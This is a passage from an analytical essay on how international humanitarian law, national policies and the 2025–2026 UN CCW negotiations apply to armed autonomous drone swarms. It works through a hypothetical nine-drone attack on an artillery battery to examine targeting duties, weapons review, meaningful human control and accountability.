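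The command's approved mission has the same emphasis and is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, according to a memo of 30 November described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The mission statement doesn't mention doctrine or human judgment. The memo's deadlines cover guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

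The Senate committee's broader draft would create a robotics command whose responsibilities would include "doctrine development," according to the Arms Control Association. Under the 2023 directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes joint doctrine on autonomous weapons, while the services and Special Operations Command develop doctrine for the weapons they design. Unless Congress or the Pentagon changes this arrangement, the new command will probably influence doctrine mostly through what it buys and how it trains people.

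The directive will need adjusting in any case. It requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review. The new command is meant to have "service-like authorities", but it isn't on that list because it didn't exist in 2023.

### Britain, France, NATO and China

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. A commander who ordered a swarm to attack any artillery in a fixed area for 30 minutes could therefore argue that setting those limits was enough human involvement. The American position is similar and leaves the same uncertainty about what is appropriate.

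In a 2021 opinion, the ethics committee of France's armed forces ministry advised the country to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined roughly as those that can change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by military command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set the limits and remain in control. A leader drone that divided eight guns approved as targets among its followers would be acceptable. One that lowered its own confidence threshold when it found too few targets might not be, depending on whether a commander had allowed for that.

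NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, consists of broad principles, and member states keep their own weapons policies. The most relevant principle here is governability, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For a swarm, operators would have to be able to do this to the followers as well as the leader.

China has not published a directive comparable to the American one. Its clearest definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons is in a paper it submitted to UN talks in 2018, which described them as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the process, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features, a swarm with a working abort command would not meet the definition, even if software had chosen every target.

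These British, French, NATO and Chinese standards all concern how people limit or stop a weapon, regardless of how many drones it consists of. As with the American definitions, the result of applying them depends on whether one assesses the leader, a follower or the whole swarm.

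## Targeting law when the choices are divided among drones

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on choosing targets in war. The United States has not ratified it, but its central duties are also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. Most of these rules apply to each "attack". The commander in the test case launches one mission with eight followers against eight guns, which could count as one attack or eight.

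### One attack or eight?

Under Article 49 of the Protocol, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even in defense. The article contains no rule for counting attacks, and there are at least three ways to count them.

| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the test case | Support in the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone's strike | Eight | Article 49, because each dive is an act of violence |
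| Strikes on a group of targets, close together in place and time | One if the guns stay together, more if they scatter | Article 51, which limits when several targets may count as one |
| The whole mission | One | Article 57, which addresses people who plan attacks, and people plan missions |

If each strike is an attack, someone has to verify each target and weigh the civilian harm around it. This reading fits Article 57, which requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked". It also means that a strike on a farmhouse is judged separately, even if the mission as a whole succeeds. Some experts at a workshop held that "every shot is an attack", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik objects that this reading would rule out autonomous weapons entirely if a commander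 must also make a legal determination for every attack. His objection is weaker than it looks, because opponents of these weapons would welcome that result.

The US government leans towards the broadest reading. In a 2019 paper that SIPRI quotes, it argued that a single firing might be only part of an attack. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have emphasised that military advantage means the advantage of an attack "as a whole", which implies that an attack can have several parts. This reading has no obvious limit. Under it, a swarm that operated for three days and struck 60 objects would have made one attack, with one legal assessment at the start. The disarmament group that Richard Moyes leads has argued that the structure of the law breaks down unless an attack has boundaries.

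Article 51 offers a middle course. It prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as one. This implies that several objects can sometimes form one target, and that the distance between them matters. Kwik would group strikes that are close together in place and time. In an example from the Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik works, an autonomous weapon fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks at noon. Three hours later, it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting each shot gives 13 attacks, and counting each tank gives eight. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the strikes on the platoon count as one attack and those on the four tanks on separate routes count as four.

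By the same method, the test case is probably one attack if the guns stand a few hundred metres apart and the followers strike within a minute. It becomes several if the guns scatter across the box and the swarm hunts them for 18 minutes. This reading seems the most workable of the three, although commanders would still have to judge how close in distance and time the strikes must be to count as one attack.

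### When the attack begins

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treats each engagement of a specific object by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this to the law on mines, where several rules apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If the swarm in the test case had an order to attack any artillery in the box and struck eight guns, it would have made eight attacks, all of which began at minute 0.

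The American paper took the opposite view, that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. A strike at minute 20 could then be an attack that began at minute 20, when nobody was in contact with the swarm. This view makes the commander's position more awkward, even though it sounds more permissive, because an assessment made before minute 0 would concern a future attack and have to remain valid until that attack began. On either view, the people who plan an attack have duties before it starts.

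### What the planners owe

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari finds that most states now take a broader view. The British military manual, for example, includes anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack. In the test case, the broader view covers the commander who sets the terms and the operator who approves the battery. It probably leaves out the engineer who wrote the rule for dividing the guns among the followers, since participants in SIPRI's workshop generally accepted that the duty doesn't directly cover weapons development.

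| Duty under Article 57 | What people can do before launch | What remains during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the targets are military | Establish that the eight objects are guns | Confirm that the object ahead of each follower is one of them |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Choose the warheads, the hour and the lost-link behaviour | Send a drone with a smaller warhead, if one is free |
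| Refrain from an attack with excessive civilian harm | Estimate the harm and the military advantage | Revise the estimate if civilians arrive or the battery stops firing |
| Prefer the less dangerous of equivalent targets | Rank the guns by risk to civilians | Apply the ranking if drones are lost |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it | Give the warning | Allow time for people to leave |
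| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Arrange for someone or something to be able to do it | Notice the problem and stop |

A commander attacking guns that stay in place can therefore do in advance much of what targeting law requires. The clearest exception is deciding whether to cancel the attack, because that depends on facts that emerge later.

Verification also continues during the mission. Sari divides it into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those tests. With a list of eight guns, people can complete the first three parts before launch, though their information may become outdated, and each follower's software does the fourth. Nobody can finish verifying before launch if the order is to attack any artillery,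 because the target hasn't been found yet. Even when a target is on an approved list, the Danish and Norwegian manuals require attackers to keep reassessing it until they strike.

Countries require different levels of certainty before an attack. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and excludes "mere speculation". These differences could affect how a military sets its software. If a follower attacked only objects with a 60% chance of being a gun, every strike would meet the Norwegian test, but about 40 in every 100 would hit something else, which would be hard to call reasonable certainty. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake because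 the right level depends on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification.

The duty to prefer targets that endanger civilians less can conflict with how a swarm allocates tasks. Suppose three followers crash, and the remaining five can attack any five of the eight guns with similar military benefit. If gun 2 stands beside a farmhouse, it should be one of the three left alone under Article 57. An auction based on flight time would still assign a drone to gun 2 if it were close. The commander could prevent this before launch by ranking gun 2 last, but only if the software accepts a ranking and the commander knows that the auction does not account for nearby farmhouses.

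### Who cancels when nobody is in contact?

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. In the test case, the operator may learn at minute 13 that a family is sheltering beside gun 4 but have no way to tell the drones. A follower may have the family in its camera's view but run software that detects only guns.

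The law doesn't require the impossible, so the operator doesn't break it by failing to send an order through a dead link. But the commander chose before launch what the swarm would do without contact, which was a choice of means and methods. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a swarm that waited for contact could also have stopped the battery in time, the commander would need a good reason for sending one that continued without it.

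States disagree about whether a person must be the one who stops the attack. According to SIPRI, some think the duty to cancel requires human involvement and judgment while the weapon is applying force. Germany has argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary, and that people need only "sufficient assurance" that it will act foreseeably and within the law. The ICRC wants designs that let a person monitor the weapon and intervene, with a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where that isn't possible. It also warns that technical safeguards alone don't amount to taking all feasible precautions.

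Sari describes three ways to handle duties that arise after launch. The weapon can send what it senses to a person, who makes the assessment. It can make the assessment itself, although almost everyone agrees that current software can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Only breaking off looks realistic for a swarm out of contact, though this makes the weapon much less useful. Sari adds that damage to civilian property is harder to avoid than harm to people, and a strict rule that covered the farmhouse would protect gun 2 permanently.

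### Four expected casualties, or half a casualty eight times

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose, for illustration, that each strike in the test case destroys its gun and has an expected toll of 0.5 civilian casualties, and that losing five guns puts the battery out of action. The law sets no numerical threshold, and these figures alone would not establish whether the harm was excessive.

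| Guns destroyed | Total expected civilian casualties | Effect on the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Still in action |
| 4 | 2.0 | Still in action, but much weaker |
| 5 | 2.5 | Out of action |
| 8 | 4.0 | Out of action, with little further advantage |

Before launch, a commander who treats the mission as one attack compares 4.0 expected casualties with the advantage of eliminating the whole battery. If someone instead judges each strike as it comes, the last three add 1.5 expected casualties for little further advantage. Those three strikes could be excessive even if the mission as a whole is not. They may still bring a smaller, less direct advantage, since the enemy could otherwise move the surviving guns to another battery.

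Judging each strike in isolation can also mislead, because the first four strikes leave the battery in action. Each could seem to offer too little military advantage to justify the harm, even though the fifth can't silence the battery without them. When targets form one larger military objective, the ICRC sensibly still requires the attacker to assess each strike, but allows the assessment to take account of what the strike contributes to the larger attack. In its example, an attacker sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of an operation against an enemy's air defences. Strikes without such a connection must each be justified on their own. If a class order led the swarm to guns from two unrelated batteries, the commander couldn't use the value of silencing one to justify harm around the other.

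The harm and the advantage being compared have to cover the same strikes. A commander who weighed 0.5 casualties against the advantage of destroying the whole battery for each of the eight strikes would count the battery's destruction eight times. It would be more accurate to credit each of the first five strikes with part of that advantage, and each of the last three with only the value of one more gun.

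Commanders send more drones than they need because some will fail. Suppose each follower has a 70% chance of destroying its gun. Five followers would have only about a 17% chance of destroying five guns, while eight would have about an 81% chance, so sending eight is reasonable. But if the swarm attacked one gun at a time and stopped once it had destroyed five, it would have the same chance of success with an average of about 6.8 strikes instead of eight. If each strike causes an expected 0.5 civilian casualties, whether or not it hits the gun, total expected casualties fall from 4.0 to about 3.4.

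Article 57 could require such a stopping rule even if 4.0 casualties would not be excessive, because attackers must always take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm. Whether the rule is feasible depends on how well gun crews could use the time between strikes to escape or shoot back, and on whether the drones can tell a destroyed gun from a damaged one. If all eight followers dive together, nobody can call off the last three based on the results of the first five, so whoever decides to attack simultaneously also accepts that additional risk to civilians.

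A class order makes proportionality much harder to assess, because the commander doesn't know which guns the swarm will find or who will be near them. Sari concludes that someone or something must assess proportionality after the weapon has chosen its target. Pollard (2024), in *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, uses the moment when people authorise deployment as the reference point and concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would be unlawful. The ICRC would let commanders assess every possible strike in advance, but only within limits tight enough to make that realistic, including a limit on the number of strikes.

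Those limits matter for distinction as well as proportionality. In the ICRC's view, activating an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Under that standard, a commander who knew that trucks regularly crossed the box, and that the software sometimes mistook trucks for guns, would have trouble defending an order to attack any gun found there. An order limited to eight listed guns is easier to defend, provided the software reliably keeps the drones to the list.

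### Must a person judge every target?

Some lawyers argue that existing law already requires a human judgment about each particular target. The argument has four premises:

1. Article 57 places its duties on people.
2. Those duties require judgments about context, such as whether an object is military and whether the harm would be excessive.
3. The duties apply to the specific object about to be attacked.
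4. People may not delegate these legal judgments to a machine.

It follows that a person must judge each object before a weapon strikes it. Moyes has taken roughly this position, and Sari notes that Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go on to conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful.

The ICRC accepts most of the premises but not that conclusion. The 2026 edition of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". But it allows a person to make them in advance for all the strikes a weapon might carry out. The person then judges a set of possible targets without having to know which of them the weapon will hit.

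Opponents argue that the law binds people to a result and leaves the method open. They accept that the duties fall on people but reject the fourth premise, since a person can be responsible for a task without performing every step. According to SIPRI, the United States has argued that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon. American statements require a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time but allow some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, as long as it stays within its programmed target profile and area.

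The word "result" is slightly misleading here. Sari points out that the negotiators rejected a duty to *ensure* that every target was military and instead required people to do everything feasible to verify it. An attacker who does so but hits a civilian truck therefore hasn't broken this rule, while one who doesn't has broken it even if the target turns out to be a gun. The reply would be more accurate if it said that the law requires adequate verification but doesn't specify who or what must carry out each part.

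Sari defends this version and argues that the ICRC's position is unstable. If only people may make the legal judgments, and they must make them before activation, nobody can judge the specific object that the weapon later finds. That would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't believe. The ICRC could answer that a person who has established that only warships can trigger a strike has judged every possible target well enough. This answer is fairly convincing on an empty sea but much less so in an area that civilian trucks can enter.

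The text of the Protocol seems to favour Sari's reading, but that reading can still require human judgment when software is available. Sari thinks the duty to do everything feasible requires people to be involved if they can feasibly verify a target and would do it more reliably than the software, other things being equal. In the test case, that is a strong argument for having the operator look at a new image before each dive while the link works. It doesn't rule out every strike without this check, because the delay could sometimes put the attacker at such a military disadvantage that the check wouldn't be feasible.

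In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. Their argument is normative, so it could succeed without showing that Article 57 already requires a person to judge every target. It could also support new treaty rules.

### Reviewing the whole swarm

When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of the Protocol requires them to determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Verbruggen recommends critical analysis early in development, because defence projects rarely change course once states have invested money and prestige in them.

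Reviewing each drone separately would be easier but would miss any choice of target that is split between the leader and its followers. Verbruggen describes a swarm as a configuration, not a type of system, and Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so reviewers have a good legal reason to examine how the drones operate together. They also have a technical reason, because Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules of individual robots produce the behaviour of the group.

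A review of the whole swarm would still need to test individual drones, since a faulty camera can undermine an otherwise good design. Reviewers would also have to examine the rule that combines the drones' readings into one decision. Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute article that reviewers should be able to identify, before the first flight, where a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation. For the test case, they would need to do this separately for normal flight, loss of the operator's link and loss of the leader.

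The ICRC thinks complex swarms with emergent behaviour may fail the review altogether. If machine learning makes their effects impossible to anticipate, it considers them likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful in any setting. This view is too broad if it covers swarms that are unpredictable only in how the drones fly or which drone attacks each approved gun. SIPRI also reports disagreement about weapons that keep learning after deployment. Several workshop participants considered them inherently indiscriminate, but a few thought learning could make a weapon more reliable if the military had tested and reviewed that ability first.

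States must carry out a new review if a modification changes how a weapon functions or affects what it does. Applied to a swarm with a leader, that standard would probably work as follows:

| Change | Is a new review necessary? |
|---|---|
| An identical drone becomes leader | No, if the original review covered succession |
| A drone with a weaker camera becomes leader | Yes, unless the original review covered that camera |
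| Retrained software recognises different objects as guns | Yes |
| A new rule divides targets among the followers | Yes, if it can affect which targets the swarm attacks or the harm around them |
| The followers keep a wider formation | Usually not, unless they attack whatever they find along the way |
| The swarm grows from 8 followers to 80 | Probably, because communication and the scale of a mistake both change |

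The original legal review has to cover every drone that could take over as leader, or the software has to prevent an unreviewed drone from leading an attack. Nobody can conduct another review in the seconds after enemy fire destroys the leader.

If units retrain their recognition software every few days, a full review each time would be impractical. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance and require each new version to pass the same tests, including tests on images of civilian lorries and guns under netting. A version that did worse, or that added a new type of target, would need a full review before anyone used it in an attack.

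## Whether control at the level of the swarm is enough

Targeting law leaves open whether a person must judge each object before a drone strikes it. Governments have been debating much the same question in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They now agree that autonomous weapons need some human judgment, but disagree on how close to each strike that judgment must come. In the test case, the question is whether a person can approve the attack on the battery once or must approve each of the eight dives.

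Swarms have been a side issue in these talks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the chair's summary of a 2016 meeting, according to which "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained" over swarms. They thought coordination among drones can rule out human control in some circumstances but doesn't have to.

### From guiding principles to a draft text

The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed in 2018 that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. Eleven guiding principles followed in 2019. One of them allows people and machines to interact in various ways and at different stages of a weapon's life, as long as the weapon's use complies with international law. Approval before launch and approval before each dive fit that principle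 equally well, so the principles don't help to choose between them.

In 2025 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people could sometimes exercise judgment and control earlier, before the weapon starts selecting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists this among the chair's questions.

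GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of 18 December, was closer to the second answer. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that can pick out and attack a target without an operator involved in those tasks. That wording suits swarms better than the American definitions. A leader that only selects targets and followers that only attack them count as one combination, so nobody has to decide which of the nine drones is the autonomous weapon.

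The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures that states should take to ensure it.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | In the test case |
|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Met if the commander or operator did so before minute 0 |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Met: one battery, 30 minutes, one box, and at most eight strikes if each follower can attack once |
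| The system can't significantly change the mission's parameters without human intervention | Depends on the software; not met if it may lower its own confidence threshold |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism | After minute 12, met only if the drones can disarm themselves |
| A defined perimeter, and military targets only | Met in the order; in practice it depends on navigation and recognition errors |

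Because of the "and/or" in the fourth measure, a timer that disarmed every follower at minute 30 would satisfy it, even though the operator would still have no way to spare the family beside gun 4 at minute 13. None of the five measures requires a person to look at a particular object before a drone attacks it. The draft therefore accepted control at the level of the swarm, within limits. An earlier version from November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that lacked context-appropriate control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

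### What changed on 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it in private on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

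The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Austria's account supports the Post's. At a meeting the following week, the Austrian delegate complained of important deletions and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

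For swarms, the provision on reviewing targets was probably the most important loss. If it required a person to review each object, a leader drone with a class order would have needed approval before every dive. If reviewing a list was enough, the operator in the test case would have complied before launch.

The requirement for human judgment and control remained, but its wording apparently changed. The December draft had "human judgement and control", while in September both In den Bosch and the Turkish delegation referred to "control and human judgment". Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, but the phrase occurs in two separate sessions, so a transcription error is unlikely.

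The new word order weakens the requirement, because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A government could argue that a commander supplied the judgment by planning the mission, and that the software supplies the control by keeping the swarm within its set limits. A United Nations transcript of the debate on this paragraph shows that one delegation had wanted to keep the concept of human control so that legal responsibility for a war crime could be determined.

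Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch also stated for the record how the group understood "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of that session. It means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. It doesn't mean a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon given a class of targets to choose from therefore counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, while a weapon sent against a group that people have picked apparently does not.

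The operator in the test case picked the battery, so the text, including its requirements for judgment and control, may not apply to the swarm. But In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. The same nine drones could probably carry out the order "destroy any artillery in the box". On that view, they are an autonomous weapon whatever order they have today, and the exception covers only swarms that can't accept an order to attack a class of targets.

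In den Bosch asked states to read the two sentences on targets "together and consistently", but doing so doesn't resolve the conflict. A government that wants fewer restrictions will prefer to look at the order, and one that wants more will look at the software.

### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The next step was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, where any state could block a decision. Before it opened, more than 70 states had accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

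*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. A majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. The proposal had become a "framework protocol" by Friday afternoon and "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" by two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were out of the text by half past three. Løvold openly sides with the supporters of a treaty in the newsletter, but the outcome it describes matches other reporting.

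States agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". So for at least two more years, no CCW rule specific to autonomous weapons will settle whether approving a battery is enough.

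### Three standards for one battery

People often use the three main standards as if they were interchangeable, but they give different results once the link fails.

| Standard | Main users | Minutes 0 to 12 | After minute 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | Passes if the operator knew how old the image was | Probably passes |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | December 2025 draft | Passes, unless the software can change the mission's parameters | Undecided |
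| "Meaningful human control" | ICRC and campaigners | Passes if the operator checks newer images and can abort | Fails if the swarm keeps attacking |

The American standard concerns judgment, which a person can complete before launch, so it barely covers the 18 minutes after the radio fails.

The draft's standard adds a requirement for control, but "context-appropriate" lets the amount vary. Whether the swarm meets the standard after minute 12 depends on whether the drones can disarm themselves and whether their software can change its own limits. The test case specifies neither, so it does not settle the result. However, an inspector could check both, which is the standard's main strength.

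"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but philosophy offers a fairly precise one with two conditions, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) sets out. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it, including their changing instructions. *Tracing* requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects.

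The swarm can pass the tracing condition if the commander knew what it would do without a link. It fails the tracking condition after minute 12, because the operator's instructions no longer reach it and its software may detect only guns. If the followers broke off whenever their cameras showed people, they would respond to one more relevant fact, but still not to a cancelled order. A swarm that returned or held its fire when it lost contact would pass, because it would no longer be using force that needed control.

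### Who wants control close to each strike?

The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants people to control each use of force. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons, and that chains of command must always be human. Article 36, the group led by Richard Moyes, popularized the phrase in 2013 by calling for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. What this demand requires for a swarm depends on how attacks are counted. One approval might be enough if the whole mission is one attack, but eight are needed if each dive is a separate attack. This is probably why Moyes cares so much about giving an attack clear boundaries.

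Austria, one of seven states that led the push for a binding protocol, told the September meeting that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems". That could mean approving every dive, or approving a mission and keeping the power to stop it.

The ICRC takes a position between the two camps. It accepts legal judgments made before launch but wants to narrow what people may then leave to the weapon. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. The ICRC reasons that a tank will still be a military objective when the weapon arrives, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by noon.

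The eight guns would qualify as military by nature under either a list order or a class order. Under an effect order, the swarm might select a farmhouse that the battery was using as its command post, and a farmhouse is not military by nature. The restriction would also not protect the family, because gun 4 is a real gun and would still be a permitted target.

Other states accept judgment exercised through planning, limits and the chain of command. The United States has defended that view for years, and at the review conference it favoured voluntary norms. In September, Russia called human control an important element but wanted states to choose its "specific forms and methods", and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under that position, almost any arrangement could count as human control, including a single order to a thousand drones.

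Turkey's delegate was more specific, stating for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, a weapon may also perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The statement doesn't mention swarms, but it is about as clear a defence of swarm-level control as any state offered in September.

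In its statement that month, China supported further rules within the CCW but did not explain what kind of control they should require. India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. India was not among the three states that voted against the next one a year later. Those votes were about the UN process, so they are poor evidence of how India would want a commander to control a swarm.

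### "Commanders have never approved every shot"

The best argument for swarm-level control comes from ordinary military practice. A commander who orders an attack on a hill doesn't approve each bullet, and the attack is still considered under control. An order that gives nine drones a target list, a bounded area and a 30-minute limit is tighter than most orders to infantry, so it seems odd to demand closer control of the drones.

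The objection is that the infantry still exercised human judgment after receiving the order. Soldiers who reached gun 4 and saw a family beside it could hold their fire without asking anyone. Commanders can give general orders partly because other people will apply them to the situation they find, but when a swarm receives the same general order, software applies it.

The earlier model of trucks and guns gives a rough idea of how much that last look helps. By minute 12, there was about a 9% chance that a civilian truck was standing beside any given gun. If the chances are independent across the eight guns, the chance that at least one has a truck beside it is about 53%. Suppose that someone looks before each strike, notices a truck 80% of the time (an invented figure) and then calls off that strike. The chance of striking at least one gun with a truck beside it falls to about 14%. Better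 recognition software would not lower the 53%, because every one of those strikes hits a real gun.

Supporters of swarm-level control can fairly reply that many accepted weapons have no such soldier. A crew that shells a target 20 kilometres away can't see it either. But a person chose the point where the shell lands, and it arrives in a minute or so. An observer who sees a family can often stop the firing after the first round. A list order against dug-in guns is quite similar to this at first, but much less so after 18 minutes without contact. A class order isn't similar at all, since an ordinary shell doesn't search for a target. Mines do work without anyone looking, but they are an awkward precedent because most states have banned the anti-personnel kind.

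Another reply is that soldiers judge badly when they are tired, frightened or angry. Russia claimed in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Software might well misidentify fewer lorries than an exhausted gunner. That would be a real gain, but only in identifying objects. The soldier at gun 4 has identified the object correctly and holds fire because of something whoever gave the order didn't foresee.

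So the argument from commanders' practice works for a list order based on a fresh image and carried out within minutes, but not for a class order in an area that civilians can enter. In cases between these, like the test case, it depends on whether something replaces the soldier's last look, such as a fresh image for the operator or a rule that makes followers break off the attack when they detect people.

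### What an operator can see, contest and override

An operator who approves every strike doesn't necessarily have more control than one who gives a single order. Longo's review, published in November 2026, gives some reasons why. It is a selective review of existing literature and includes no new experiment. It comes from a Dutch project that develops swarms for soldiers as well as first responders, but it focuses on civil disaster response, where a swarm might search for survivors and help set rescue priorities. Rescuers rarely face an enemy who jams their radios or builds decoys, so the same safeguards would probably work less well in war.

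Longo argues that people must be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it, so having a human in the loop is not enough. The first difficulty is that operators never see the scene itself, only sensor data that the software has already combined, scored and ranked. In the test case, a display might show eight identical red gun symbols even though the software is 99% confident of seven and 61% confident of the eighth. Longo recommends that displays show such uncertainty and any conflicting data.

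Contesting means being able to disagree with part of what the software proposes. If the operator can only accept or reject the whole plan, the only way to spare gun 4 is to leave all eight guns in action, which the operator will be reluctant to do. A button that removes one gun from the plan makes it much easier to act on a doubt about that gun. To override the plan, the operator's change must also reach the drones in time, as in the disaster-relief auction where a person could outbid a robot.

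Longo also describes how a legal duty to exercise judgment can be reduced to an approval procedure, and then to a prompt to click. Operators may then keep formal responsibility without any practical chance to interrupt or dissent. Under a treaty that required approval of every strike, an operator could end up clicking eight confirmation boxes in 40 seconds. Campaigners for control over each strike would therefore also need to specify how much time and information the operator gets.

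But Longo doesn't side with them entirely. The review rejects the idea that a responsible person must always be in conscious control with a full view of the situation, calling it unrealistic for complex systems. Longo argues instead that people need to be able to recognise good reasons to act differently, respond to them within their role, and get useful feedback afterwards. A commander of a whole swarm could meet those conditions, provided the display and procedures support it.

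The Dutch project is also exploring *adaptive autonomy*, in which software estimates the operator's mental state from signals such as heart rate or brain activity and adjusts how much the swarm does by itself. Longo worries that operators may not understand why the autonomy level has changed, and wants them to be able to contest or override the change. Adaptive autonomy is a sensible way to relieve a tired operator of a search drone. But the operator of an armed swarm would probably be most overloaded when all eight followers sent attack requests at once. If the software then took over the approvals, it would remove human judgment just before the strikes. It would be safer for the swarm to delay the attack when the operator is overloaded.

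## Who answers for a leader drone's decisions

A leader drone that divides eight guns among eight followers does a job a lieutenant might do with a platoon. Armies have long let junior officers make such choices and have rules for who answers when the choices go wrong. If a leader drone were enough like a lieutenant, those rules could cover it with little change.

### The lieutenant and the leader drone

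In *mission command*, a superior states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. U.S. Army doctrine describes it as using orders "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". One example in the Army's manual is Ulysses Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman. Grant told Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the South's war resources, but left the plan of campaign to him.

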